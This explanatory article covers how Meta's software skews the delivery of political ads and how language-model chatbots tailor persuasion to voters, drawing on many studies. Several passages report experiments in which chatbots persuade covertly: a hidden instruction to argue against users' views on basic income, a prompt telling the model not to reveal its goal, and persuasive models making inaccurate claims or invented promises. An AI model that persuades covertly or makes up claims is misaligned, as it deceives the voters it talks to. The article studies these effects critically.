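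The contrast between parties is more convincing than any single gap. If the gaps arose only because men outnumbered women on Facebook, all six parties should have reached more men than their settings implied, but the Greens reached fewer. Something that differed between the parties must have caused the contrast, and it could have been Facebook's response to their ads or the interests and lists they chose.

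Prices varied even more. An average ad got 127 impressions per euro. The Greens got 36, the FDP 182 and the AfD 203, more than five times as many as the Greens. Bär and colleagues suggest that Green voters' higher incomes make them expensive to reach, and that the AfD's inflammatory topics attract attention. The ad's objective could also matter, because a party that asks for people likely to click or donate will usually pay more per impression than one that asks for reach.

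They also trained a model to predict impressions per euro from everything Meta disclosed about the ads. It explained only 40% of the variation, which is good evidence that outsiders lack important information. But the missing information includes bids and objectives, which sponsors can set, as well as how delivery works, so the algorithm does not account for all of the other 60%.

The article's further claim that the algorithm favours populists is harder to accept. The AfD got only 2.81 more impressions per euro than the model predicted, or about 2% of the average. The FDP, which is not populist, exceeded its prediction by 12.83. The model's inputs also included the party's name, so its predictions probably already included some of any advantage specific to the AfD.

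### Men, women and populist parties in 2024

Four of the same researchers studied the question again with a much larger set of ads. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 110,000 ads from the three months before the 2024 European Parliament election. The ads came from 453 parties and 968 candidates in 25 countries and cost over €23 million. France and Portugal are missing because they restrict political advertising before elections.

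The researchers kept only ads that did not target one gender, then compared populist parties with the rest. Across all the ads, 54.1% of the people reached were men. Populist parties' audiences were more male than other parties' in 16 of the 22 countries where populists advertised. The pattern was strongest in Germany and Sweden. In Estonia, Cyprus and Slovakia, populist ads reached more women than men.

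The researchers used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how one factor is related to an outcome while holding others constant. They controlled for the country, the ages targeted, whether the ad's wording was positive or negative, features of its images, the weekday, how long the ad ran, and how many other political ads were running in that country. With these factors held constant, an ad being from a populist party was associated with a 6.2-point difference.

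That number is the effect on the male share minus the female share, but the paper's abstract wrongly describes it as a male share 6 points higher. If men are a share m of the audience and women are the rest, the difference is m − (1 − m), or 2m − 1. It rises by two points for every point added to the male share, so an effect of 6.2 points means the male share is 3.1 points higher. Other parties' audiences had an average difference of 7.3 points, which is about 53.7% men. Adding the populist effect gives about 56.8%.

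The paper's appendix is mostly consistent with this arithmetic. When the researchers use the plain male share as the outcome, the effect for far-right parties falls from 7.0 points to 3.5, and the effect for far-left parties, whose audiences contained more women, goes from −7.4 to −3.9. For populist parties, though, the appendix lists 6.2 again instead of the expected value of about 3.1, which looks like a mistake.

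The precision is also uncertain, because the standard error is 0.2 points in the main model but about 2 points in appendix versions that leave out a few controls. If the larger figure is closer to the truth, the increase in the male share could be anywhere from about 1 to 5 points. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Matching populist ads with similar ads from other parties gave a difference of 4.6 points, and using only the last month of the campaign gave 5.8, both on the doubled scale.

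A more important limitation of the regression is that the researchers had the ages and genders that sponsors selected, but not the interests, behaviours, job titles or locations. Their controls also don't cover uploaded lists or lookalike audiences. Ads with those settings stayed in the sample as long as they were open to both men and women. A party could have aimed an ad at people interested in hunting and reached mostly men because most eligible users were men, and the ad would still have contributed to what the title calls a discrepancy in algorithmic delivery.

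Lists can have the same effect even if no one changes a demographic setting. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) tested a lookalike audience that Facebook had built from registered Democrats in North Carolina. The audience contained 51% of the people on a large list of Democrats but only 32% of those on a similar list of Republicans. A lookalike audience made from a mostly male list of party supporters could easily be mostly male too. Most of the German ads from 2021 used some targeting of the kind missing from the European regression, so the omission could affect a large part of the data.

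Bär and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims from their data. Their conclusion that algorithmic delivery "plays a central role" in political exposure, "beyond advertisers' explicit intent", is therefore too strong.

### Rival explanations

Meta attributes skew partly to differences in how much people use Facebook. Those differences cannot explain the American results, because the ads ran to the same people at the same time, and a difference in activity would have affected every ad. The neutral ad supports this conclusion, since it reached 6,822 liberals and 6,584 conservatives on the first day of the week-long test. In the European study, adjusting for each country's share of male users reduced the populist effect only slightly, from 6.2 points to 5.3. But the adjustment used national averages, so it could have missed a party's choice of towns or interests where men were especially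 active.

Rival bids are harder to rule out as an explanation in the archive studies than in the American experiments, where paired ads had the same budgets and faced the same competitors. The European regression counts competing political ads, but most ads on Facebook and Instagram are commercial. If shops bid heavily for women, which would fit the Dutch prices, and populist parties bid less than other parties, the populists would lose more of the auctions to reach women. The researchers had no data on bids or objectives, so they could not test this.

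The other possibility is that men really are more interested in populist ads, and conservatives in Trump. This is probably true to some extent, but the delivery software still produces the skew by predicting that interest and acting on it, even when the prediction is right. Real interest does affect whether the skew seems reasonable. The disguised ads show that Facebook's software acted on the linked page before users had reacted to anything partisan, but its prediction may well have been based on years of accurate data about similar people.

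The 3.1 extra points of men can be attributed to the algorithm only if populist and other parties did not differ in the interests, lists or locations they targeted, or in their bids or objectives, in any way that affected the gender balance, which is a lot to assume. The controls could also hide some of the algorithm's effect, because Facebook's software responds to an ad's images and wording, and holding those constant removes skew that arose in delivery. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. The American tests show that delivery can favour like-minded voters, so the software probably contributed something in Europe too, but archive data can't be used to measure how much.

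### Meta's defence of uneven delivery

Meta's researchers agree that different ads reach different people. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, call the effect "intentional" and argue that it is useful, because an advertiser choosing between two ads wants to know how each will perform in practice, including how well the software finds people who respond to it. Three of the five authors are full-time Meta employees and a fourth works there part-time.

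Researchers examined 181,890 A/B tests from spring 2025. In an A/B test, Meta randomly divides users into groups, makes each group eligible for a different version of a campaign, and then delivers the ads as usual. The researchers compared the people each version reached on traits such as age and gender, and on 72 numbers that Meta's ad-ranking software uses to describe a person. In 22% of the comparisons, the averages were more than 0.2 standard deviations apart. Many of the versions also differed in targeting or objectives, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of content.

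A narrower comparison included only tests in which both versions had the same audience, budget, bid settings and optimization goal. Differences of that size appeared in 14.4% of comparisons when advertisers asked for results such as purchases, but in 5.1% when they asked for awareness, an objective that spreads an ad widely. The advertiser's choice of objective therefore also influences how much the software can sort people.

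Under still tighter conditions, including a single image and about one impression per person, the imbalance almost disappeared. But only 20 advertiser tests met those conditions, and the researchers found 17 of those after searching two more years of data. They also ran one test of their own, with five ads shown only in Facebook's news feed, and found no imbalance.

Those results seem to conflict with the week-long Sanders and Trump test, which also used "Reach" and limited how often each person saw an ad. Several differences could explain this. Burtch and colleagues studied advertising in general, where two versions of an ad may differ by little more than a photograph. They could not compare party affiliation directly, although the 72 numbers may partly reflect it. Their threshold of 0.2 standard deviations can also miss small effects. For gender, it is about 10 percentage points, well above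 the 3.1-point effect in Europe. They also ran significance tests, which can detect smaller differences, and they warn that no configuration guarantees balance.

Saying the effect is intentional addresses advertisers' concerns better than voters'. A shoe shop is usually happy for Meta to find the people most likely to buy, and a candidate may be happy for it to find likely supporters. But the voters who never see the ad haven't agreed to this, and they can't learn about it from the Ad Library.

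Independent researchers still regard paired ads as the way to isolate the platform's algorithm from the advertiser's targeting, as in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), an outside audit of ads for opportunities such as housing. But Meta has since banned political advertising in the EU, so repeating the Dutch experiment today would break its rules. Parties have kept advertising anyway. Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"* (2026) reports that University of Amsterdam researchers checked about 7,000 paid ads in Dutch from early 2026 and found more than 500 from parties or local candidates. Those ads could supply data for another archive study, but not for a controlled comparison.

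## Automated campaigns that choose both the audience and the wording

In those experiments, researchers wrote every ad, fixed every setting and left only the delivery to the platform. Many advertisers now let the platform decide much more. Meta's automated Advantage+ tools can widen an ad's audience, rewrite its text, change its images and move money between parts of a campaign. Hale (2026) reported in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that advertisers using the newest set need to supply only "context and guidance".

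### Audiences the sponsor only suggests

Suppose the candidate with the fuel-tax ad wants to reach women aged 25 to 35. Under ordinary targeting, a man of 60 cannot see the ad. If the candidate turns on Meta's Advantage+ audience tool, Meta treats the same choice as a suggestion and can show him the ad if its software predicts that he will respond.

Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, a guide updated in June 2026, lists the limits that the software cannot cross: location, language, minimum age and any uploaded list of people to exclude. The sponsor cannot set the minimum age above 25 or set any upper age limit. Gender is not one of these limits, and *Advantage+ Audience Best Practices Guide*, by the advertising practitioner Jon Loomer, confirms that a chosen gender, age range, interest or customer list is only a suggestion.

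The eligible audience for the candidate's ad is therefore nearly every adult in the district. If 70% of the people reached are women, the suggestion may have steered the software towards them, or the software may have found that women clicked and would have shown the ad mostly to them without the suggestion. A record of the settings would have to list suggestions separately from limits. An entry listing "women, 25 to 35" would wrongly imply that men were ineligible, while "all adults" would omit the candidate's suggestion.

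A campaign can also turn on Advantage+ audience without noticing. When an advertiser creates a new group of ads through Meta's API and leaves age, gender, interests and lists at their defaults, the tool is on unless the advertiser switches it off. A candidate who wants to reach every adult in the state, and so leaves those settings alone, will therefore be using it by default.

Meta expands some audiences without giving sponsors a choice. According to Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, also updated in June 2026, the company automatically expands interests and lookalike audiences for many optimization goals, including clicks and landing page visits but not reach. If a sponsor asks for clicks from people interested in hunting, Meta may therefore show the ad to people with no recorded interest in hunting. The expansion does not change the sponsor's locations, ages, genders or exclusions.

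### Generated versions and shared budgets

Meta's software can also write the ad. In the sample in Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, an advertiser submits the line "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price", and the system returns it with four alternatives, including "Get LED TVs at affordable prices". The system bases the alternatives on the original text, the advertiser's earlier ads and the advertiser's Page.

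The system then pauses the ad so that the advertiser can read the new lines before switching it on. If any line is unacceptable, the advertiser can create the ad again without text generation, according to the guide. The advertiser therefore approves the set of wordings but does not decide who sees which one. The same guide describes a tool that makes several backgrounds for a product photo and delivers the one the audience is "most likely to respond to".

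Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* describes many smaller changes an advertiser can allow. The software can adjust an image's brightness, use the advertiser's headline as the main text, or dub an English video into Spanish in a voice like the original speaker's. It can also pick the "most relevant" user comment to display below the ad. This would be an odd feature for a candidate to use, because someone else's words would appear with the candidate's paid message.

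Newer tools go further. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio that makes versions of a video with different lengths, sound, captions or endings. The trade publication PPC Land lists "text personas" among Meta's personalization features for generated ads.

Advertisers cannot always check the ads that automated tools produce. In the trade newsletter *Meta's AI comes for housing and financial services ads*, Gupta Media warned of a Meta feature that turned swipeable ads into automatically scrolling ones for users likely to prefer them, with no preview and no way to opt out. It also reported that Google creates missing material, such as a video, for its Performance Max campaigns. Advertisers had to ask a Google representative for an exemption, which lasted only 90 days.

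The software can also move money between groups of ads if the advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign instead of one for each group. PPC Land says Meta requires a campaign-wide budget for its Advantage+ budget tool. If the candidate budgets $50 a day for ads aimed at men and $50 for ads aimed at women, each group gets its share. If the two groups share $100 a day, the software can spend $80 on whichever produces cheaper clicks. Separate budgets were the suggested correction for delivery skew, and a shared budget removes that correction.

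### Which tools political sponsors may use

Political sponsors can probably now use Meta's automated audience tools. An earlier version of Meta's *Advantage Targeting* ruled out automation for "Special Ad Categories", a regulated group covering housing, jobs, financial products and politics. The June 2026 version no longer has that restriction. Jon Loomer's *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting* reports that Advantage+ audience came on by default after he selected a special category.

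Loomer does not specify which category, and Gupta Media's account of the change names only housing, employment and finance. But Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, states that the label does not affect the audience options for political ads. That suggests candidates now have the same audience tools as commercial advertisers.

The rules on generated content are less clear. In November 2023, a month after launching its generative tools for advertisers, Meta banned their use in political ads, as Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune. Meta's notice, quoted by BusinessLIVE (2023), said political advertisers "aren't currently permitted" to use the features, which Meta was still testing. When Meta later opened the tools to more advertisers, EMARKETER's *Meta is expanding access to AI-generated creative tools* reported that political advertisers would still be barred.

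Meta does not appear to have announced an end to the ban, and its June 2026 guide to the generative features has no rule about political ads. In 2026 Meta also changed the disclosure rule in its political ads policy. The rule had covered realistic media that was "digitally created or altered", and it now covers media made with "third-party generative AI tools". The change doesn't show whether the ban is still in place, because Meta may have left out its own tools either because political sponsors still can't use them or because it means to label their output itself.

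Whether or not Meta lets political advertisers use its generative tools, a campaign can write fifty versions of an ad with an outside language model and upload them. Meta requires disclosure only for certain realistic images, video and audio, so the campaign doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote the text. Meta's help page on labelling distinguishes generative AI, which makes content, from the machine learning models that help determine which ad each person sees. The 2023 ban applied to the generative tools, so Meta's software could still help decide which voters saw which of the fifty versions, even if it was not allowed to write them.

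Google lets political sponsors target ads by location, age and gender but not by interests or uploaded lists, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*. RTTNews reported in 2023 that Google would block political keywords as prompts in its generative ad tools.

### How software learns who should get which version

Computer scientists call this a *contextual bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to spend some money finding out which pays best, and wants to spend the rest on that machine. In advertising, each version of an ad is a machine and a click is a payout. The problem is "contextual" because the best version may differ from person to person, so the software uses data about each person to choose.

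A simple system would run this loop:

1. A person becomes available, and the system collects what it knows about them, such as their age, location and past clicks. Call this x.
2. For each version v, it estimates p(v, x), the chance that such a person will respond to that version.
3. Usually it shows the version with the highest estimate. Occasionally, say one time in ten, it picks a version at random to learn more.
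4. It records whether the person responded.
5. It updates its estimates and waits for the next person.

The estimate p(v, x) plays the same role as the estimated action rate in Meta's auction. Meta has not published exactly how it chooses between versions, and its models are far more elaborate, so the loop is only a sketch of how such a system can work. Without the random picks in step 3, a version that did badly with its first few viewers would never be shown again.

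The sponsor supplies the goal, the money, the firm limits on the audience, and either the ad versions or the material software uses to write them. The goal shapes what the system learns, so if the sponsor chooses clicks, the system may favour the angriest version, whereas choosing donations might favour a different one. The system can end up showing one version mostly to men without anyone writing a rule to do so. It can pick up that pattern from the pages people have visited, without data on their gender.

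### The same table from two different rules

Suppose software has written two versions of the fuel-tax ad for the candidate's campaign. Version A is about the cost of running a pickup truck, and version B is about the cost of driving children to school. The campaign reaches 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Saw A | Saw B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Women | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
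| Total | 1,100 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Men's share | 73% | 22% | 50% |

The campaign's overall audience is half men and half women, but men make up 73% of the people who saw A (800 of 1,100) and 22% of those who saw B (200 of 900). Most men in the district heard about trucks, while most women heard about the school run.

A strategist could have produced this table by instructing the system to show A to 80% of the men and 30% of the women. The learning loop could also have produced it. Suppose the system first tests both versions on 200 men and 200 women, with half of each group seeing A and the other half seeing B. Four of the 100 men who see A click, compared with two of the 100 who see B. Among women the numbers are reversed. The system then shows A to 700 of the remaining 800 men and 200 of the remaining 800 women. Adding the test groups gives the figures in the table.

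A reporter could ask a strategist who wrote the rule why the campaign decided to talk to women about the school run. If the system learned the rule instead, the strategist might not know about it. The campaign would still be responsible for running both versions and telling the system to seek clicks, but it would not have decided that men and women should hear different things.

The differences in the table could also be due to chance. If men had the same 3% chance of clicking on either version, and each version were shown to 100 men, the click counts would still differ by two or more about half the time. A system that acted on such a small gap would be sorting voters based on a chance difference. The random tests in the loop should eventually correct the mistake, but a campaign with a small budget may run out of money first.

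### When the platform removes targeting options

The use of automated audiences grew while Meta was removing manual targeting options, including many political ones in January 2022. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* examined what political advertisers did afterwards. It used the targeting summaries of 22,479 accounts that ran political ads to Americans in the month before the 2022 midterms.

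To find stand-ins for party, the researchers compared how common each interest was among registered Republicans and Democrats in seven Southern states, and gave it a skew:

skew = (Republican share − Democratic share) / (Republican share + Democratic share)

The result ranges from −1, when only Democrats have the interest, to 1, when only Republicans do. Facebook estimated that 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats were interested in Ted Nugent, a conservative rock musician, so his skew is (12.3 − 5.2) / (12.3 + 5.2), or about 0.4.

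Sponsors still reached the same groups after the explicit labels were removed. Political advertisers spent about $3 million on ads that excluded people interested in Nugent, and $3.7 million on ads that excluded fans of another conservative musician, Kid Rock. They also spent $1.3 million on ads aimed at people interested in *Black-ish*, a sitcom with a party skew of −0.41 and a much larger skew by race. Of the interests that Republican-leaning accounts used for targeting, nearly five leaned Republican for every one that leaned Democratic.

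The researchers also argue that removing targeting options "shifts the power" over who hears political speech from the advertiser to the platform. A sponsor who can no longer select conservatives has to find a stand-in such as Nugent or rely on Facebook's software, as Facebook encouraged advertisers to do when it removed the settings. Finding stand-ins takes data and skilled staff, so the researchers expect the change to favour incumbents and rich campaigns.

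The spending figures support the claim about stand-ins. The claim about power is an inference, since the researchers did not measure how much of each audience the software chose, and their results show that many sponsors kept considerable control in 2022. Meta's newer tools strengthen the inference because the software can automatically look beyond the interests a sponsor selects, so an ad aimed at people who like *Black-ish* can also reach other people.

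Broad automated audiences are arguably an improvement, because a sponsor who cannot select a narrow group will find it harder to send that group a message nobody else sees. Loomer could not see how such audiences would cause discrimination and remarked, "You'd think it would be the opposite". The proxies study itself calls a very short list of permitted settings, such as broad location, the most immediate and feasible remedy, but warns that this would leave more to the delivery algorithm.

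Limiting sponsors to broad audiences does stop them from directly excluding or targeting a particular group, which can be a serious abuse. Members of an excluded group have no chance of seeing the ad, whereas uneven delivery usually leaves them some chance. Before the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to lower turnout among Black Americans, chose interests such as "Malcolm X" to reach them. It could not have targeted them this directly with only broad settings.

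With a broad audience setting, the agency might still have reached mostly Black users by writing ads that mostly they would click on. Loomer overlooks this possibility, which the experiments with identical audiences make hard to dismiss. Broad settings seem likely to stop a sponsor who needs to control exactly who sees a message, but not one who is content to reach mostly the right people. They also remove evidence of whom a sponsor wanted to reach, such as the agency's choice of "Malcolm X".

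### Many versions in one archive

The Ad Library would show that versions A and B reached different audiences only if the candidate ran them as separate ads. The archive would then have two entries, one with an audience that was 73% men and one with an audience that was 22% men. A reporter who found both would at least know that men and women had mostly seen different messages. If A and B were two texts inside a single ad, the archive would show only their combined audience, which was 50% men.

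Meta's text generation puts the versions it writes into a single ad, as with the five lines about televisions. A political sponsor who uploads several texts to one ad would create the same kind of record. The public therefore gets less information when software matches wording to people within one ad than when each wording runs as a separate ad.

The public summary of targeting settings does not show which message went to which audience either, because it combines an advertiser's ads. If it lists interests in both NPR, the public radio network, and *Duck Dynasty*, a reality show popular with Republicans, the advertiser may have sent each group a different message or aimed the same ad at both, according to the proxies study.

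Separate entries also have a drawback, because readers have to find them and work out which belong together. A reporter who finds one version of an ad might never find another. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran up to 175,000 variants of an ad in a day, before the Ad Library existed. In February 2026, Meta (2026) reported more than 18 million American entries in the library.

### The 2026 midterm elections

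By late October 2026, people tracking the ads had identified more than 200 midterm commercials made with generative AI, according to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. That count doesn't show how many campaigns let software decide which voters saw which version.

*The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), an opinion article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, describes campaigns producing more ad versions "at unprecedented speed". It explains that they can use AI to turn an approved ad into hundreds of variations for different audiences and to optimize delivery. The article argues for an industry transparency standard and does not say how many campaigns worked this way. It is decent evidence that the method was available, but weaker evidence that it was common.

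Meta limited what sponsors could do with such tools in the last week of the campaign. From 27 October to 3 November, it accepted no new political ads in the United States. Ads that had appeared at least once could continue, but *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's rule that sponsors could change only the bid, budget and end date, or pause and restart the ad. They could not edit the content, placement, targeting or optimization.

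The restrictions applied to the sponsor's edits, but Meta's auctions still determined who saw each ad, using predictions that change as people respond. If the candidate had entered that week with versions A and B both running, the share of women who saw B could have risen from 70% to 90% by election day, even though Meta did not allow the candidate to change the wording during that time.

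## How language models tailor political messages to one person

*Tailoring* means fitting the content of a message to a person or group, not choosing who receives it. Versions A and B of the fuel-tax ad existed before any voter saw them, so a reporter who found both could read them. A language model that texts with voters writes each message after the voter's last reply, so two neighbours can get different arguments from the same campaign, and perhaps nobody at the campaign has read either one.

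### Inside a persuasive conversation

Before each reply, a campaign chatbot's software gives the model several pieces of text. One is the sponsor's instruction, which sets the position to argue for and often the method. The voter usually doesn't see it. For example, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) instructed a chatbot to argue for a policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. A commercial chatbot also gets background material. Convos, an American company that runs text conversations for campaigns, uses a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026).

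The sponsor can add what it knows about the person, such as their age, party or opinion on the issue. The software also includes the conversation so far, so the model can use details from earlier messages, such as a voter's mention of working nights.

The model composes a reply from all this, drawing on what it learned in training. It doesn't normally pick from a list of approved arguments, but a developer can add a step that chooses among several drafts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some models drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then chose the draft it predicted would change the person's mind most.

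Finding out which version of an ad works takes clicks from many people, whereas a chatbot can change its argument each time the voter replies, even after a single sentence. But the chatbot has only the voter's next message, not a click, to judge whether the new argument worked.

### Guessing a voter's politics

A model can also infer things about a person that it was not given. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models could identify people's party from their posts. They used posts from 3,511 Debate.org members who had described themselves as Republicans or Democrats, and from about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had consistently won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

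The researchers measured accuracy with an F1 score, which falls both when a model wrongly puts people in a party and when it misses people who belong there. They averaged the scores for the two parties. Random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect guessing would score 1. These are the results for GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models:

| What the model read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
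| One text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A person's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A person's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

For the last two rows, the researchers combined the model's guesses about each person, using only the texts for which it reported the most confidence. Religion was almost as revealing as politics on Debate.org, with a score of 0.742. Sports, music and fashion revealed less, although mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla were useful clues. The results held up when the researchers removed texts that might have contained hidden political content.

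The 0.799 figure probably overstates what a campaign could achieve. The Reddit users were all committed partisans, and the model had up to 100 comments from each. A texting chatbot may get only three or four short replies, so the first row is a better guide. Even there, a single Reddit "text" contained everything a person had recently written in one forum. In a state such as North Carolina, a campaign can look up a voter's party registration instead.

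A chatbot relies more on what it infers about a voter when it has no voter file. Inference also makes disclosure harder. If a model treats a voter as a Republican because of how she writes about church, a list of the personal data the campaign supplied will not include her party.

### How much tailoring adds

Earlier research on microtargeting gave mixed results. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies in which messages matched to readers' psychological profiles beat generic ones, and others in which matching added little.

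Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test so far. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, each of whom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

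The researchers personalised messages in three ways. They gave the model the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They trained models on conversations paired with those details and nine more, including age, gender and party. They also gave the same details to the model that chose between draft replies. The table compares the average benefit of personalisation with that of other changes.

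| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the replies of an open-source model | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 release of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

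No kind of personalisation added more than one point in any of the studies. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points. By that rough measure, personalisation added as much as one or two more claims. The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, so some of the 0.30 may come from other features of conversations with many claims.

The 0.43 figure measures only the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, because the chatbots without personal information could still read people's replies and adapt to them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that difference may be due to adaptation, but a conversation also has room for more facts and holds people's attention for longer. A cleaner test of adaptation would send people replies written for somebody else's conversation,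 though many of those would make no sense as answers.

Later work also suggests that the amount of information matters most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters, over 18,978 conversations. The models beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' typing speed and message length, the models made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

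In most of the human-led conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. The models' advantage also held in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined, so using information to persuade seems to work on nearly everyone.

The ad experiments by Meguellati and colleagues support the same conclusion, but less directly, because the ads were for products. In the first, 400 people compared ads that a language model and human experts had written for particular personality types. They chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time, which is statistically a tie. In the second, 800 people compared ads that used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and they chose the model's 59.1% of the time. The model therefore had an advantage only with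 the general ads, but the second experiment also added images, and neither experiment compared tailored and untailored ads by the same writer. People may also prefer an ad without being persuaded by it.

Other results are more favourable to tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones. A chatbot that guesses a voter's politics from a few texts will often be wrong, so it might do better with a generic message. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the evidence conflicting and cites an argument that personalisation needs to use richer psychological traits, such as moral values, instead of demographics.

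Nearly all of these political experiments measured opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, found that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but their effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour. Tailoring might therefore affect donations or turnout more than it affects opinions.

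For opinions, though, it is fairly clear that giving a chatbot personal information about a voter adds little to its persuasiveness. This makes one common fear about the disclosure gap less pressing, that software will use private data to find the one argument a person cannot resist. A notice listing the data a chatbot used would describe a minor part of its influence. The instruction given to the chatbot seems more important, and when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people that instruction, the persuasive effect fell by about half.

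The gap still matters for other reasons. The instruction to use facts made the March 2025 GPT-4o more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Opponents and journalists can check a public ad but never see a private conversation. A campaign that promises lower taxes to one voter and more spending to her neighbour has misled at least one of them, even if neither changes their vote.

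### When there is no ad, audience or purchase

The Ad Library's record requires an ad to copy, an audience to count and a buyer to name. A texting campaign still has a list of phone numbers, which works like an eligible audience, and someone pays for the service. When a voter asks a general-purpose chatbot about the fuel tax, there may be no list and no payment.

Suppose the candidate's campaign gives a texting company 20,000 phone numbers and a folder of campaign material, and tells it to argue against the fuel tax. A staff member writes the first message, which asks how fuel prices are affecting the recipient's household. Maria, a nurse, answers that she drives to night shifts because no buses run then. She asks whether the tax would at least fix the road to the hospital. The chatbot replies warmly that the tax would cost her about $15 a month, that night workers have to drive, and that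 the candidate would repair the road from existing funds.

| Element | Who fixed it |
|---|---|
| Maria gets a text | The campaign, which supplied her number |
| The opening question | The campaign's staff member |
| Opposition to the tax | The campaign, through its instruction |
| Night shifts and the hospital road as topics | Maria |
| The argument that night workers have no choice | The model, applying its training to Maria's reply |
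| The $15 and the promise about the road | The campaign, if they are in its folder; otherwise the model |
| The warm tone | The developer's training, unless the campaign asked for it |

Even if Maria saved the whole exchange, she would not know whether the candidate had promised to repair the road or the model had made it up. The campaign would be responsible either way, because it put the chatbot in touch with her. But a reporter would need to see the folder and the instruction to find out how the promise came about.

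A developer's training can change how persuasive a model's messages are, even when sponsors give the same instruction. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 6,157 people in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 argued for the same positions with the same prompts, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive.

Training can also affect which claims a model gets wrong. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for political candidates in three countries, including the United States before its 2024 presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved people towards the candidate they liked less, whether that was Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in their commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade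 voters*, that the chatbots made less accurate factual claims when supporting right-wing positions. They warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", in a passage quoted by Nature Asia. Two rival campaigns could therefore both tell a model to be truthful and get different amounts of false information. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could differ.

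Users' own questions limit how much a sponsor or developer can persuade them through a chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of these people never encountered it.

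On a yes-or-no version of the question, the hidden instruction moved people by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single open attempt at persuasion moved another group by 21 points. A broader measure did detect a small effect of the hidden instruction. The rarity of these conversations only partly explains the weak effect, since people who had more of them were not persuaded more. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a long argument.

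Real users also seldom bring up voting. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation.

A party can influence what chatbots tell voters without paying or instructing anyone. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of how chatbots present the parties' economic arguments. The study found that models were more likely to reproduce a party's case coherently when the party had framed it consistently across campaign material, official records and news coverage. A press release could therefore shape what a chatbot tells a voter months later.

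Researchers can partly separate these influences by replaying a conversation. Velez and colleagues fed people's earlier messages to the chatbot with the hidden instruction added, to see how often it would bring up basic income. An investigator could keep Maria's messages and change only the campaign's instruction or only the model. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the investigator would have to repeat the test many times. They would also need the transcript, the instruction, the folder and the exact version of the model, just as the researchers who ran paired Facebook ads needed to know all the settings.

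### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

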